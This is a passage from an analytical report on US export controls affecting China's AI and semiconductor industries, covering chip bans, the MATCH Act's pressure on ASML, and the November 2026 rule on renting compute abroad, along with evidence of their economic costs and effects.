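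That last finding partly reflects how the sample was chosen. It includes only firms that kept reporting for at least three years after their listing, so any that collapsed at once are missing. The typical firm was also modest in size, with about 640 employees and revenue of 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million). Huawei had a different experience. Its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold one of its phone businesses, but by 2024 it had almost returned to its 2020 level.

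The losses of listed firms do not measure the loss to China as a whole, because an unlisted Chinese rival may well win the orders they lose. Comparing listed with unlisted firms then counts each of those orders twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. Albertson and colleagues did not try to estimate the effect on the whole economy. Replacement suppliers may also have limited the damage. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. If revenue still fell by more than half, the new suppliers were probably worse or more expensive, or customers had begun to avoid listed firms.

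Trade figures give more direct evidence about the chip rules themselves. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's research service, studies monthly exports of 32 kinds of chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment from January 2017 to August 2024. It covers four rounds of product controls between 2020 and 2023, including those of October 2022 and late 2023, but excludes listings of single firms. It compares exports of the controlled products to China with exports of other products and with exports to other countries.

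The controls reduced American chip exports to China by about 21 percent, roughly the effect of a 4 percent export tax. The estimate is imprecise, and it excludes most of Nvidia's business because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Taiwan's own chip exports to China fell by about 26 percent. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to the close ties between the Taiwanese and American industries, and the ban on Nvidia's best chips is probably part of the cause. Customs data can't confirm this because they group the H100 with much simpler processors.

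Meanwhile, exports of chipmaking equipment to China from countries other than the United States rose by 66 percent on average, or about $11 billion a year, and most of the increase came after the rule of late 2023. Chinese firms were replacing American suppliers and stocking up before the Netherlands and Japan tightened their own controls. China's share of world chip production dipped only slightly after the last two rounds of controls, so for ordinary chips the controls did China little visible harm. The place to look for their effect on AI is in data centres.

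### A large gap in compute and a small gap in models

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, November 2026). SpaceX runs Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, but chips are a problem because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and its best ones use more power for the same work.

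Two sites are weak evidence of how the countries compare overall. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader count, found about 75 percent of the computing power in its sample in the United States and 15 percent in China. The sample covered only a minority of the world's AI computing, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their computing power. Both estimates still show a large American lead.

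Chinese models are much closer to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (December 2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how many months the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best publicly available closed models. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. The Chinese developer was therefore ahead of American open-weight developers, even though they can buy any chip.

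A three-month delay is much shorter than a rough calculation suggests. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold each year, and that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of almost three each year. Together, the two trends multiplied the leading developers' effective compute by about 13 each year. If a developer with 7 percent of the leader's compute, or about a fourteenth, knew all the same methods, it should have been able to match what the leader had done about a year earlier.

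Part of the difference comes from how the gap is measured. If progress has become faster since 2024, the same shortage of compute leaves a developer fewer months behind. Benchmarks can overstate the ability of a model whose developers trained it with those tests in mind. The comparison also covers only publicly available models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones.

Training one strong model takes only a fraction of a large company's chips, and the others run experiments or serve customers. A Chinese company with fewer chips can still train a strong model by concentrating them on it. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until the US revised its controls in 2023. Chinese companies could keep using the H800s they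 had already bought. They have also obtained banned chips through smugglers and have rented chips in other countries, a practice that Washington allowed until late 2026.

Following also costs less than leading. The first developer to reach a new level of capability pays for all the failed experiments along the way, many of which later developers can skip by reading the published results. Later developers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Kimi's maker, Moonshot, of doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts.

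The controls may therefore limit how much AI China can use more than they limit the quality of its best model. Every answer takes computing time, so a company short of chips can release an excellent model and still be unable to offer it to hundreds of millions of people, or to run thousands of copies of it to do research. Rankings of models do not measure this loss, which grows as AI does more of the work in an economy.

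The controls have mostly failed so far to keep China from building models near the frontier, although nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. They have done better at limiting the scale on which China uses AI.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

The most common objection to the controls is that they push China to make its own chips. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to put up with Huawei's. Once it can't, its orders fund Huawei's next generation of chips, and its engineers find and fix faults in Huawei's software. The United States then loses both the Chinese market and its leverage over China.

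An older rule offers a test of this. In June 2007 the United States began to require licences for certain goods if the exporter knew or should have known that they were for military use in China. The draft rule had covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 after a review, leaving 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had been importing the restricted goods with firms that had been importing only goods in the dropped categories.

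Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90 percent relative to the comparison firms, and imports from the whole world fell by 55 percent, so other countries made up only part of the loss. The affected firms then raised their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Their sales fell by only 3 percent. Patent applications by Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled in the relevant technologies.

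The last figure looks large because the starting point was so low. Applications rose by 0.07 per supplier each year, from about 0.02. Fifty such suppliers together filed about one relevant application a year before the rule and four or five afterwards. The researchers also had no record of who supplied whom before 2014, so they applied the 2014 network to earlier years. A firm that became good at making a restricted product after 2007 was more likely to be selling it in 2014, so this method would exaggerate the effect.

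The results for the importing firms are more robust, but they weaken in some checks. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar one, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, though the rise in patents was significant. Patents are also only a step towards a working product, and the researchers leave open whether the extra effort led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

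BIS kept the products that mattered most to the Chinese military and dropped others. China had adopted a fifteen-year plan for home-grown technology in 2006, and its planners were probably interested in the same products, so some of the extra patents in the comparison may have been due to Chinese policy rather than the American rule.

The usual reply to the objection that the controls pushed China toward self-reliance is that China wanted it anyway. China issued a national plan for the chip industry in 2014 and set up a large state fund to invest in it. Made in China 2025, the industrial strategy it published a year later, aimed for Chinese firms to supply 70 percent of core components and materials by 2025. Both plans came before the United States banned sales to ZTE or restricted AI chips. On this view, the controls cannot have caused the policy, and selling freely would only have given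 China better chips while it prepared to do without them.

The reply is right about the Chinese government's aims, but it applies less to Chinese companies. The country's internet firms kept buying from Nvidia through the years of subsidies because its chips were better and their programmers knew its software. Because of the controls, Huawei gained customers that industrial policy had failed to win for it. By October 2025 Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

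Huawei, now the largest Chinese supplier, could not make enough chips to fill the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that it could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Other estimates were several times higher, and in September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. Huawei has the money and orders to make more, but its manufacturer lacks the best lithography machines, and since December 2024 the United States has also restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The chip rules have probably increased demand for Huawei's products, while the restrictions on tools and memory have limited their supply.

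Chinese substitutes for US chips are improving. DeepSeek said that Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, December 2026). Serving users is easier for a weaker chip than training a new model. Chinese companies are also shortest of chips for serving users, so even modest substitutes reduce the harm that a cut-off can do.

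The best evidence of what Beijing wants is how it has acted since the summer of 2025. As Washington relaxed its controls, Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and then restricted the H200. If the controls had been the main reason for its self-reliance policy, it should have bought more. They may still have contributed, since three years of bans and sudden reversals had shown that American supply could stop at any time. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 roughly matched the number of 910Cs, a slower chip, that Huawei had planned to make that year. Since Beijing was willing to go without them for the sake of its own chipmakers, it is unlikely to give up much to avoid an American ban on the same chips.

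## Lithography machines and the cost to an ally

SMIC, the company that makes Huawei's AI chips, cannot buy the best lithography machines. Only ASML of the Netherlands builds them, so they are the narrowest chokepoint among the inputs to AI. The United States has pressed the Dutch government for years to keep ASML's machines out of China, and since April 2026 Congress has been considering a bill to restrict their sale to China even if the Dutch refuse. No American company sells comparable machines, so the lost lithography sales would mostly be Dutch.

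### How EUV and DUV machines differ

A lithography machine uses light to project a shrunken image of a chip's pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon coated with photoresist (one of the materials Japan restricted in 2019). A chemical then washes away part of the coating, and other machines etch the bare areas or add material to them. A factory repeats these steps for dozens of layers to build one chip.

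The finest line that a machine can print in a single exposure has a width of about

k × λ ÷ NA

λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on how the factory runs the process, and 0.3 is close to the practical limit. The table compares the best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, known as immersion machines, with standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) ones. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre.

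| | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nanometres | 13.5 nanometres |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Finest line when k is 0.3 | 43 nanometres | 12 nanometres |
| Optics | Glass lenses, with water between the last lens and the wafer | Mirrors in a vacuum |
| Makers | ASML, and Nikon with a small share | ASML |

EUV machines are hard to build because air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light. The machines therefore work in a vacuum and use extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. They make the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. ASML and its suppliers needed about twenty years to turn this into a product.

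A factory without EUV machines can still print finer lines by exposing the same layer several times and shifting the pattern slightly each time. Chinese engineers make Huawei's Ascend AI chips this way, at a higher cost and with more rejects, according to the Dutch technology news site IO+ (*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). A layer that needs four exposures occupies a machine about four times as long. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories therefore need more DUV machines and have to keep them in good order.

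### Refusing machines, parts or service

A supplier can refuse to sell new machines, to sell spare parts, or to service the machines a customer already owns. These refusals take effect at very different speeds.

| What the supplier refuses | When production suffers | How the target can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| New machines | When the factory wants to expand or to make finer chips, perhaps years later | Buy extra machines early |
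| Spare parts | When a part wears out and the factory has no replacement | Store parts, strip idle machines or copy parts |
| Service | Remote help stops at once, and output worsens over the following months | Train its own engineers |

Chinese companies have prepared for a ban on new machines. They bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and IO+ estimates that more than 300 are now running in China. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

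They cannot stockpile service in the same way. Service includes repairs, calibration, software updates and advice from engineers who see the same faults in factories worldwide. IO+ expects that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories' yields, the share of chips that work, will deteriorate within 12 to 18 months. It gives no source for this estimate, and the time would depend on how many parts a factory had stored and how much its own engineers could do.

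A new factory is more vulnerable than an established one. After the United States put the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in October 2018, American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days. The plant had not yet begun mass production, and it largely stopped work within months.

As Morgan and Kobayashi's argument about adjustment suggests, a ban on service also suits coercion better than a ban on new machines. A factory with falling yields would benefit at once if ASML's engineers came back, whereas one with three years of machines in storage would gain little from permission to buy more. Refusing to sell new machines mainly denies China future capacity. However, a long service ban would teach Chinese engineers to manage without ASML, and some critics expect them to take the machines apart, modify them and copy them.

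### Dutch controls and the MATCH Act

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. ASML has never shipped one there. From September 2023 the Netherlands also required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, and a year later it extended the requirement to two older immersion models. Washington applied most of this pressure in private, and it worked, as Drezner's model predicts for pressure on an ally.

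These controls still let ASML sell and service many machines in China. Until now, the United States has tightened its own rules first and given the Netherlands and Japan time to follow, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Many members of Congress want to end this grace period. On 2 April 2026, Republicans and Democrats in both chambers introduced the MATCH Act, short for the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). The House version, as introduced, works like this:

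- Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, US agencies list the equipment and factories it covers. The equipment must be something that China and a few other countries do not make in large volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. All immersion DUV machines are covered from the start.
- The agencies ask allies to stop selling or servicing this equipment anywhere in China. They also ask them to refuse listed Chinese factories any goods or service that US export rules can reach.
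- After 150 days, the United States applies the controls itself to equipment from any ally that has not adopted them. Officials can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allies are taking concrete steps to comply.
- When an ally adopts the controls, the United States may lift its own. If the ally later weakens them, the US agencies must reimpose theirs within 60 days.

The listed factories include all those of CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). The House version exempts foreign companies' existing factories in China, including those of South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers.

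The bill relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Any amount of American content would be enough for the rule to apply. According to ChinaTalk, firms that disobeyed could face fines, the seizure of assets or the loss of American technology.

The bill therefore uses coercion against allies, giving them a clear demand, a deadline and a way to get the American controls lifted. Its approach to China is denial, since it makes no demand of China and nothing China did would oblige Washington to lift the controls before the law expired after five years.

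### Where the bill stood on 6 December 2026

The MATCH Act was not law on 6 December 2026, and neither chamber had voted on a final text. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill 36 to 8, according to an unsigned web page, *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*. In July its supporters added it to a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill that month, while the Senate's version stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026).

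On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills to the final defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that his was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act had a good chance of becoming law. But the leaders had not yet published the bill's text, and could still change it or remove the act.

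Faisal also reports that negotiators had softened the rules on service. ASML would need an American licence to service restricted machines in China, but would not face an outright ban. The House version had also required a licence, but it obliged officials to refuse every application. If officials can approve applications, Washington can offer China service in a negotiation and later withdraw it. But the Chinese government might then expect Washington to trade the restriction away, as it did with the restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip.

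Even the fastest part of the bill would work slowly. If the president signed it at the end of December with the original deadline intact, allies would have until late May 2027. If Washington then refused all permits for service and IO+'s estimate is right, yields would start to fall in the second half of 2028. Chinese factories would have about five months to stockpile parts before the deadline. The House version addresses stockpiling only in its rules for extending the deadline, which require officials to report what they have done to prevent it.

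### Who would pay

ASML earned about €10.8 billion in China in 2025, or 33 percent of its total revenue of €32.7 billion. It has told investors to expect China's share to be about 20 percent in 2026.

Estimates of ASML's losses under the bill vary widely because they count different things. The lowest counts only revenue from servicing machines in China, usually put at $1 billion to $1.5 billion. JPMorgan's analysts expect total revenue to be 10 percent lower than it would otherwise have been (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full ban on servicing could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent.

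Dassen's percentages amount to almost €5 billion of 2025 revenue, several times the usual estimate for service. He presumably included machines that Chinese customers would not buy if nobody could maintain them. The highest estimate, $9 billion, covers all of ASML's Chinese sales. It is an upper limit because the House version would let ASML keep supplying existing foreign-owned factories in China, and other customers might buy some of the machines.

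American toolmakers have more sales at risk in total. *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines* puts the combined Chinese revenue of the three largest, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, at about $19 billion in 2025. They make equipment for other steps in chipmaking, such as etching. But they already work under strict American rules, and the bill would impose similar rules on their Dutch and Japanese competitors, which could help the American companies keep customers they might otherwise lose.

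Relative to the size of each economy, the Dutch burden is about ten times the American one. ASML's $9 billion is about 0.7 percent of Dutch output, while the American companies' $19 billion is less than 0.07 percent of American output. Both figures overstate the national loss, since they measure sales and the companies buy many of their parts abroad.

In the invented example from earlier, the narrow ban cost the sender 3 and had a 10 percent chance of success. Suppose an ally bears 2 of those 3 units. The leading state values success at 50, so it expects to gain 5 for a cost of 1. The ally cares less about the dispute and values success at 10, so it expects to gain 1 for a cost of 2. The ally refuses, although the two together would expect to gain 6 for a cost of 3. The leading state can change the ally's mind by paying it more than 1, or by threatening a penalty greater than 1.

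The House version relies mostly on the penalty. It requires officials to tell Congress what incentives might persuade allies, but it provides no money to compensate those allies.

A threat to cut ASML off from all American technology, the heaviest penalty, would be hard to believe, because ASML might then be unable to supply EUV machines to Intel, or to TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. But the House version also allows Washington to forbid the use of essential American components in machines bound for China, which would do the United States little harm. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes lasers for DUV machines, so Washington could restrict the use of those lasers.

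### The Dutch refusal and the pipeline dispute of 1982

The Dutch government rejected the bill in November 2026. A foreign ministry spokesperson told POLITICO that measures reaching beyond a country's own borders were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 30 November the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Ahead of a summit on 2 December, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". Both remarks appear in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026). People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet and has an interest in showing the allies at odds, but the remarks are consistent with what the Dutch ministry told POLITICO.

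The Dutch are willing to control exports, but they want to decide on licences case by case and object to an American law that would take away that choice. European critics also complain that Washington has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China while telling ASML to give up business there.

European governments made similar complaints in 1982. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American firms from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms that made turbines and other equipment under American licences.

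Western European governments wanted the gas and the orders, and they resented that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts, and West Germany and Italy supported their companies in doing the same. Washington penalised several of the firms that delivered. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, five months after extending them, and the Soviet Union completed the pipeline.

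The MATCH Act could meet the same resistance, but it might not fail the same way. In 2020 the United States used the foreign direct product rule to bar TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and TSMC complied. It had far more to lose in the United States than it earned from Huawei, and Taiwan's government did not order it to keep selling. The Dutch government has not said that it would order ASML to defy the United States.

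China could also punish ASML for obeying the bill. On 7 April 2026, five days after the bill's introduction, China issued regulations that allow it to take countermeasures against foreign laws that apply beyond their own borders. IO+ reports that foreign companies risk heavy penalties under Chinese decrees from this year if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. China could therefore retaliate against ASML or European industry even though Washington had demanded the restrictions.

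### China's own machines

Dassen argues that limits on ASML's sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the bill, told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry, and would eventually push ASML out of the market. People disagreed in the same way about the controls on AI chips, which probably increased demand for Huawei's products even though Beijing already wanted self-reliance. Chinese chipmakers have spent more than $13 billion on foreign DUV machines in a little over two years, and a ban on ASML's sales could similarly redirect some of that spending to Chinese toolmakers.

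China's progress is hard to judge from outside. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's best-known maker of lithography machines, has sold only older kinds of DUV machine in quantity. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from a Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming to make them by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

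A factory needs much more than a working prototype. It needs a reliable machine that can process thousands of wafers a day and align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres. According to *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, analysts do not expect China to match even today's DUV machines before about 2030. That forecast is rough, but if it is right, a ban on new machines would do little harm to CXMT and YMTC, whose stockpiles should last until about 2029. SMIC might suffer sooner if it has stockpiled fewer machines.

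The House version also tries to directly delay the development of Chinese machines. It covers Chinese toolmakers as well as chipmakers, so allies would have to stop selling components to the toolmakers. The toolmakers would then need to replace foreign parts before they could replace ASML's machines. This might gain the United States more time than a ban on new ASML machines alone, but Dutch, Japanese and other allied suppliers would also lose their component sales.

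## Cutting off rented computing: the US rule of November 2026

For years Chinese companies used data centres abroad to rent chips that the United States would not let them buy. On 19 November 2026 an American rule began to require licences for large rentals of this kind. The Chinese government threatened countermeasures, but a week later it chose to keep selling the United States some minerals it could have withheld.

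### Why rental escaped the chip rules

Export controls traditionally cover goods, software and technical data that leave a country. When a company in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia, it sends its programs and data there and gets back the results, but the chips stay in Malaysia. BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

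Ordinary commercial rental stayed legal in 2025. But according to Baker McKenzie, BIS warned cloud companies that year they might need a licence to give Chinese customers advanced chips for training AI models if the models could be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

Some of the rentals were large. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post from a data-centre contractor, reports that the Chinese firm INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Blackwells through a Japanese provider, Datasection. The United States bars sales of Blackwells to China, so both companies could rent better chips than they could buy.

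The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes American policy at the start of the year as sending "mixed signals". In January, Washington began licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and the House of Representatives voted to let the government restrict rented computing.

### Turning compute off and on

A cloud company can end a customer's access within minutes, but a ban on sales leaves buyers with the chips they already have. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements for advanced chips bound for Chinese companies' sites outside China. The guidance neither required data centres to stop using such chips nor cut off servicing, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

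A company that rents computing time cannot stockpile it the way Korean chipmakers stockpiled photoresist in 2019. It can rush a training run and keep the finished model, but it still needs chips every day to serve that model to users.

A recent American case shows how fast a supplier can withdraw a remote service. The Commerce Secretary told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic shut off access to the models, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Anthropic could not have cut off users who had already downloaded the models.

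Rental therefore suits coercion unusually well. In the invented example, the target lost 20 units under the narrow ban, of which 16 were unrecoverable adjustment costs. If a ban on rental reversed these proportions, the target would lose 4 units at once and the other 16 only if the ban continued. A target whose disputed conduct was worth 15 units would then gain by conceding even after the ban had begun. That would give the sender more reason to impose the ban, so the target would have more reason to believe the threat.

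In practice, access to rented chips is less convenient to turn off and on. The owner of a data centre will not leave its chips idle while two governments negotiate, and once it has rented them to someone else, the old customer may have to wait months for space. A customer that has lost access once may also prefer slower chips of its own. Above all, companies in Malaysia, Japan and elsewhere control the access, not the US government, and they lose rent when they cut a customer off.

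### What the rule requires

BIS released the rule on 16 November as an interim final rule, so it takes effect before the public has commented. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

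The rule's main requirement is a licence for anyone who exports advanced chips to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of compute to Chinese companies, or who moves chips there from another foreign site. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is also covered. The rule applies in the same way to Macau and to other countries under an American arms embargo.

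"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, which is the processing score from the 2022 chip rules added up over all the chips involved. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A customer can still train a capable model on 760 chips, but slowly. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which have the same processing score as the H100. With 760 H800s, the training would have taken about five months instead of two. Tencent's contracts covered 15,000 Blackwells, each of which scores more than twice as high as an H100, so together they come to roughly 40 times the threshold or more.

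Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one job over several connected sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and balance work as a single system. The rule does not restrict smaller rentals at unconnected sites. These are of little use for training a large model, which needs thousands of chips in constant communication, but they may be enough for serving users, because each question can go to a different site.

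BIS will judge applications case by case, with no stated presumption of refusal. It also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees. This spares much of the ordinary business of companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

Data centres already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

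The rule also requires licences for all exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need a licence if the exporter files regular reports. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing, and BIS could put the people and firms involved on the Entity List.

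As in the MATCH Act, the coercion is aimed at third countries. Washington told the host governments what it wanted from them and what would happen if they didn't comply. It asked nothing of China. Its aim toward China was denial, since the press release gives the purpose as preventing Chinese companies from getting round the existing chip controls.

### The question of legal authority

The rule restricts rental indirectly, through controls on the chips, and does not itself forbid data centres to give Chinese customers access. It makes the sale or transfer of the chips depend on who will use them, and requires a new licence if the owner later starts supplying Chinese customers above the threshold. BIS probably chose this approach because it has held since 2009 that its legal powers do not cover cloud services, as IAPS notes.

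The rule's indirect approach is weakest for chips that are already installed. If a Malaysian company bought its chips legally in 2025 and keeps renting them to the same Chinese customer, nobody is exporting anything. BIS can only threaten to withhold the company's next chips, which is a serious threat only to operators that plan to expand. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about whether earlier rentals were legal, so some operators may choose to dispute the matter with BIS rather than apply.

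The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would settle most of this. It would let BIS control access to a restricted item over a network, wherever the item is, if the Commerce Secretary finds that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then regulate remote access itself, including to chips inside the United States, which the November rule probably doesn't cover because installing them involves no export.

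The Senate version of the act covers only the rental of raw computing capacity. IAPS argues that this is too narrow, because a Chinese company could train the same model on a managed service, where the cloud company runs the software as well as the hardware. The House version seems to also cover finished software that customers use online, which might give BIS power over access to American AI models too. On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the act as pending.

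### What China could lose

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips (*China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, The Straits Times, 2026). If China lost a third of its advanced compute, it would have to increase the remainder by half to make up for the loss.

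IAPS reached a similar result for 2026 using a different method. It started from reports that Chinese companies might rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, and estimated that renting them would raise China's access to advanced compute by about 60 percent. Rented chips would then make up about 38 percent of the total.

No earlier American chip control threatened such a large share at once. But both figures include all the computing that Chinese companies might rent, and the rule will not cut off all of it. Small rentals and recommendation systems need no licence, and BIS may grant licences for some of the rest. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published *No Red Flags*, expects Chinese developers to move training to China and run their finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

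The Chinese government could also admit the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 has the same processing score as an H100, so these would replace about 90 percent of the 670,000 rented H100s. If Beijing keeps them out, part of the shortage will result from its own decision.

### Who pays for the rule

SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule appeared. Even if Americans bore the entire loss, it would equal about 0.04 percent of annual US output. The final loss could be much smaller, since delayed projects may go ahead once BIS starts granting licences. A Reuters report put the Chinese AI business exposed to the rule at just over $3 billion.

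The rule only requires a licence, but chip sellers went further. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the Financial Times reported on 26 November. Partners such as Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that their orders would not arrive, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). American suppliers had been similarly overcautious after Entity List announcements.

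Nvidia can probably send those servers elsewhere. Its greater risk is losing Chinese customers altogether, since companies headquartered in China or Hong Kong provided 9.5 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter, far more than its licensed sales to China. A developer in Malaysia that has built a facility and arranged a power supply is worse off, because it can't move either one. Banks have suspended some loans for such projects. The host countries therefore seem likely to bear much of the sender cost, although they had no part in the decision.

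The stock market gives no usable estimate of the American share. Nvidia's shares fell 14 percent on 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, and the Nasdaq index fell 5.3 percent (정, 2026, *엔비디어 사태 후폭풍...美中 '반도체 vs 희토류' 전쟁 재점화?*). But Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. In the same few days, investors also had to consider a forecast without Chinese data-centre revenue and a smuggling investigation involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips.

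The scandal may also have inflated the count of delayed cloud projects. Nvidia guarantees some of the obligations of smaller cloud companies, and on the day Huang resigned, Gioino (2026) reported in *That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was* that these companies had the most to lose from his resignation. Some of their lenders might have hesitated that month even without the new rule.

The rule benefited the administration at home, whatever its effect on China. On 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and the Huang affair had strengthened those in Washington who wanted tougher controls. A government with such reasons to act is easy to believe when it announces a restriction, but it is less certain to enforce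 the restriction after the criticism fades.

### Beijing's answer

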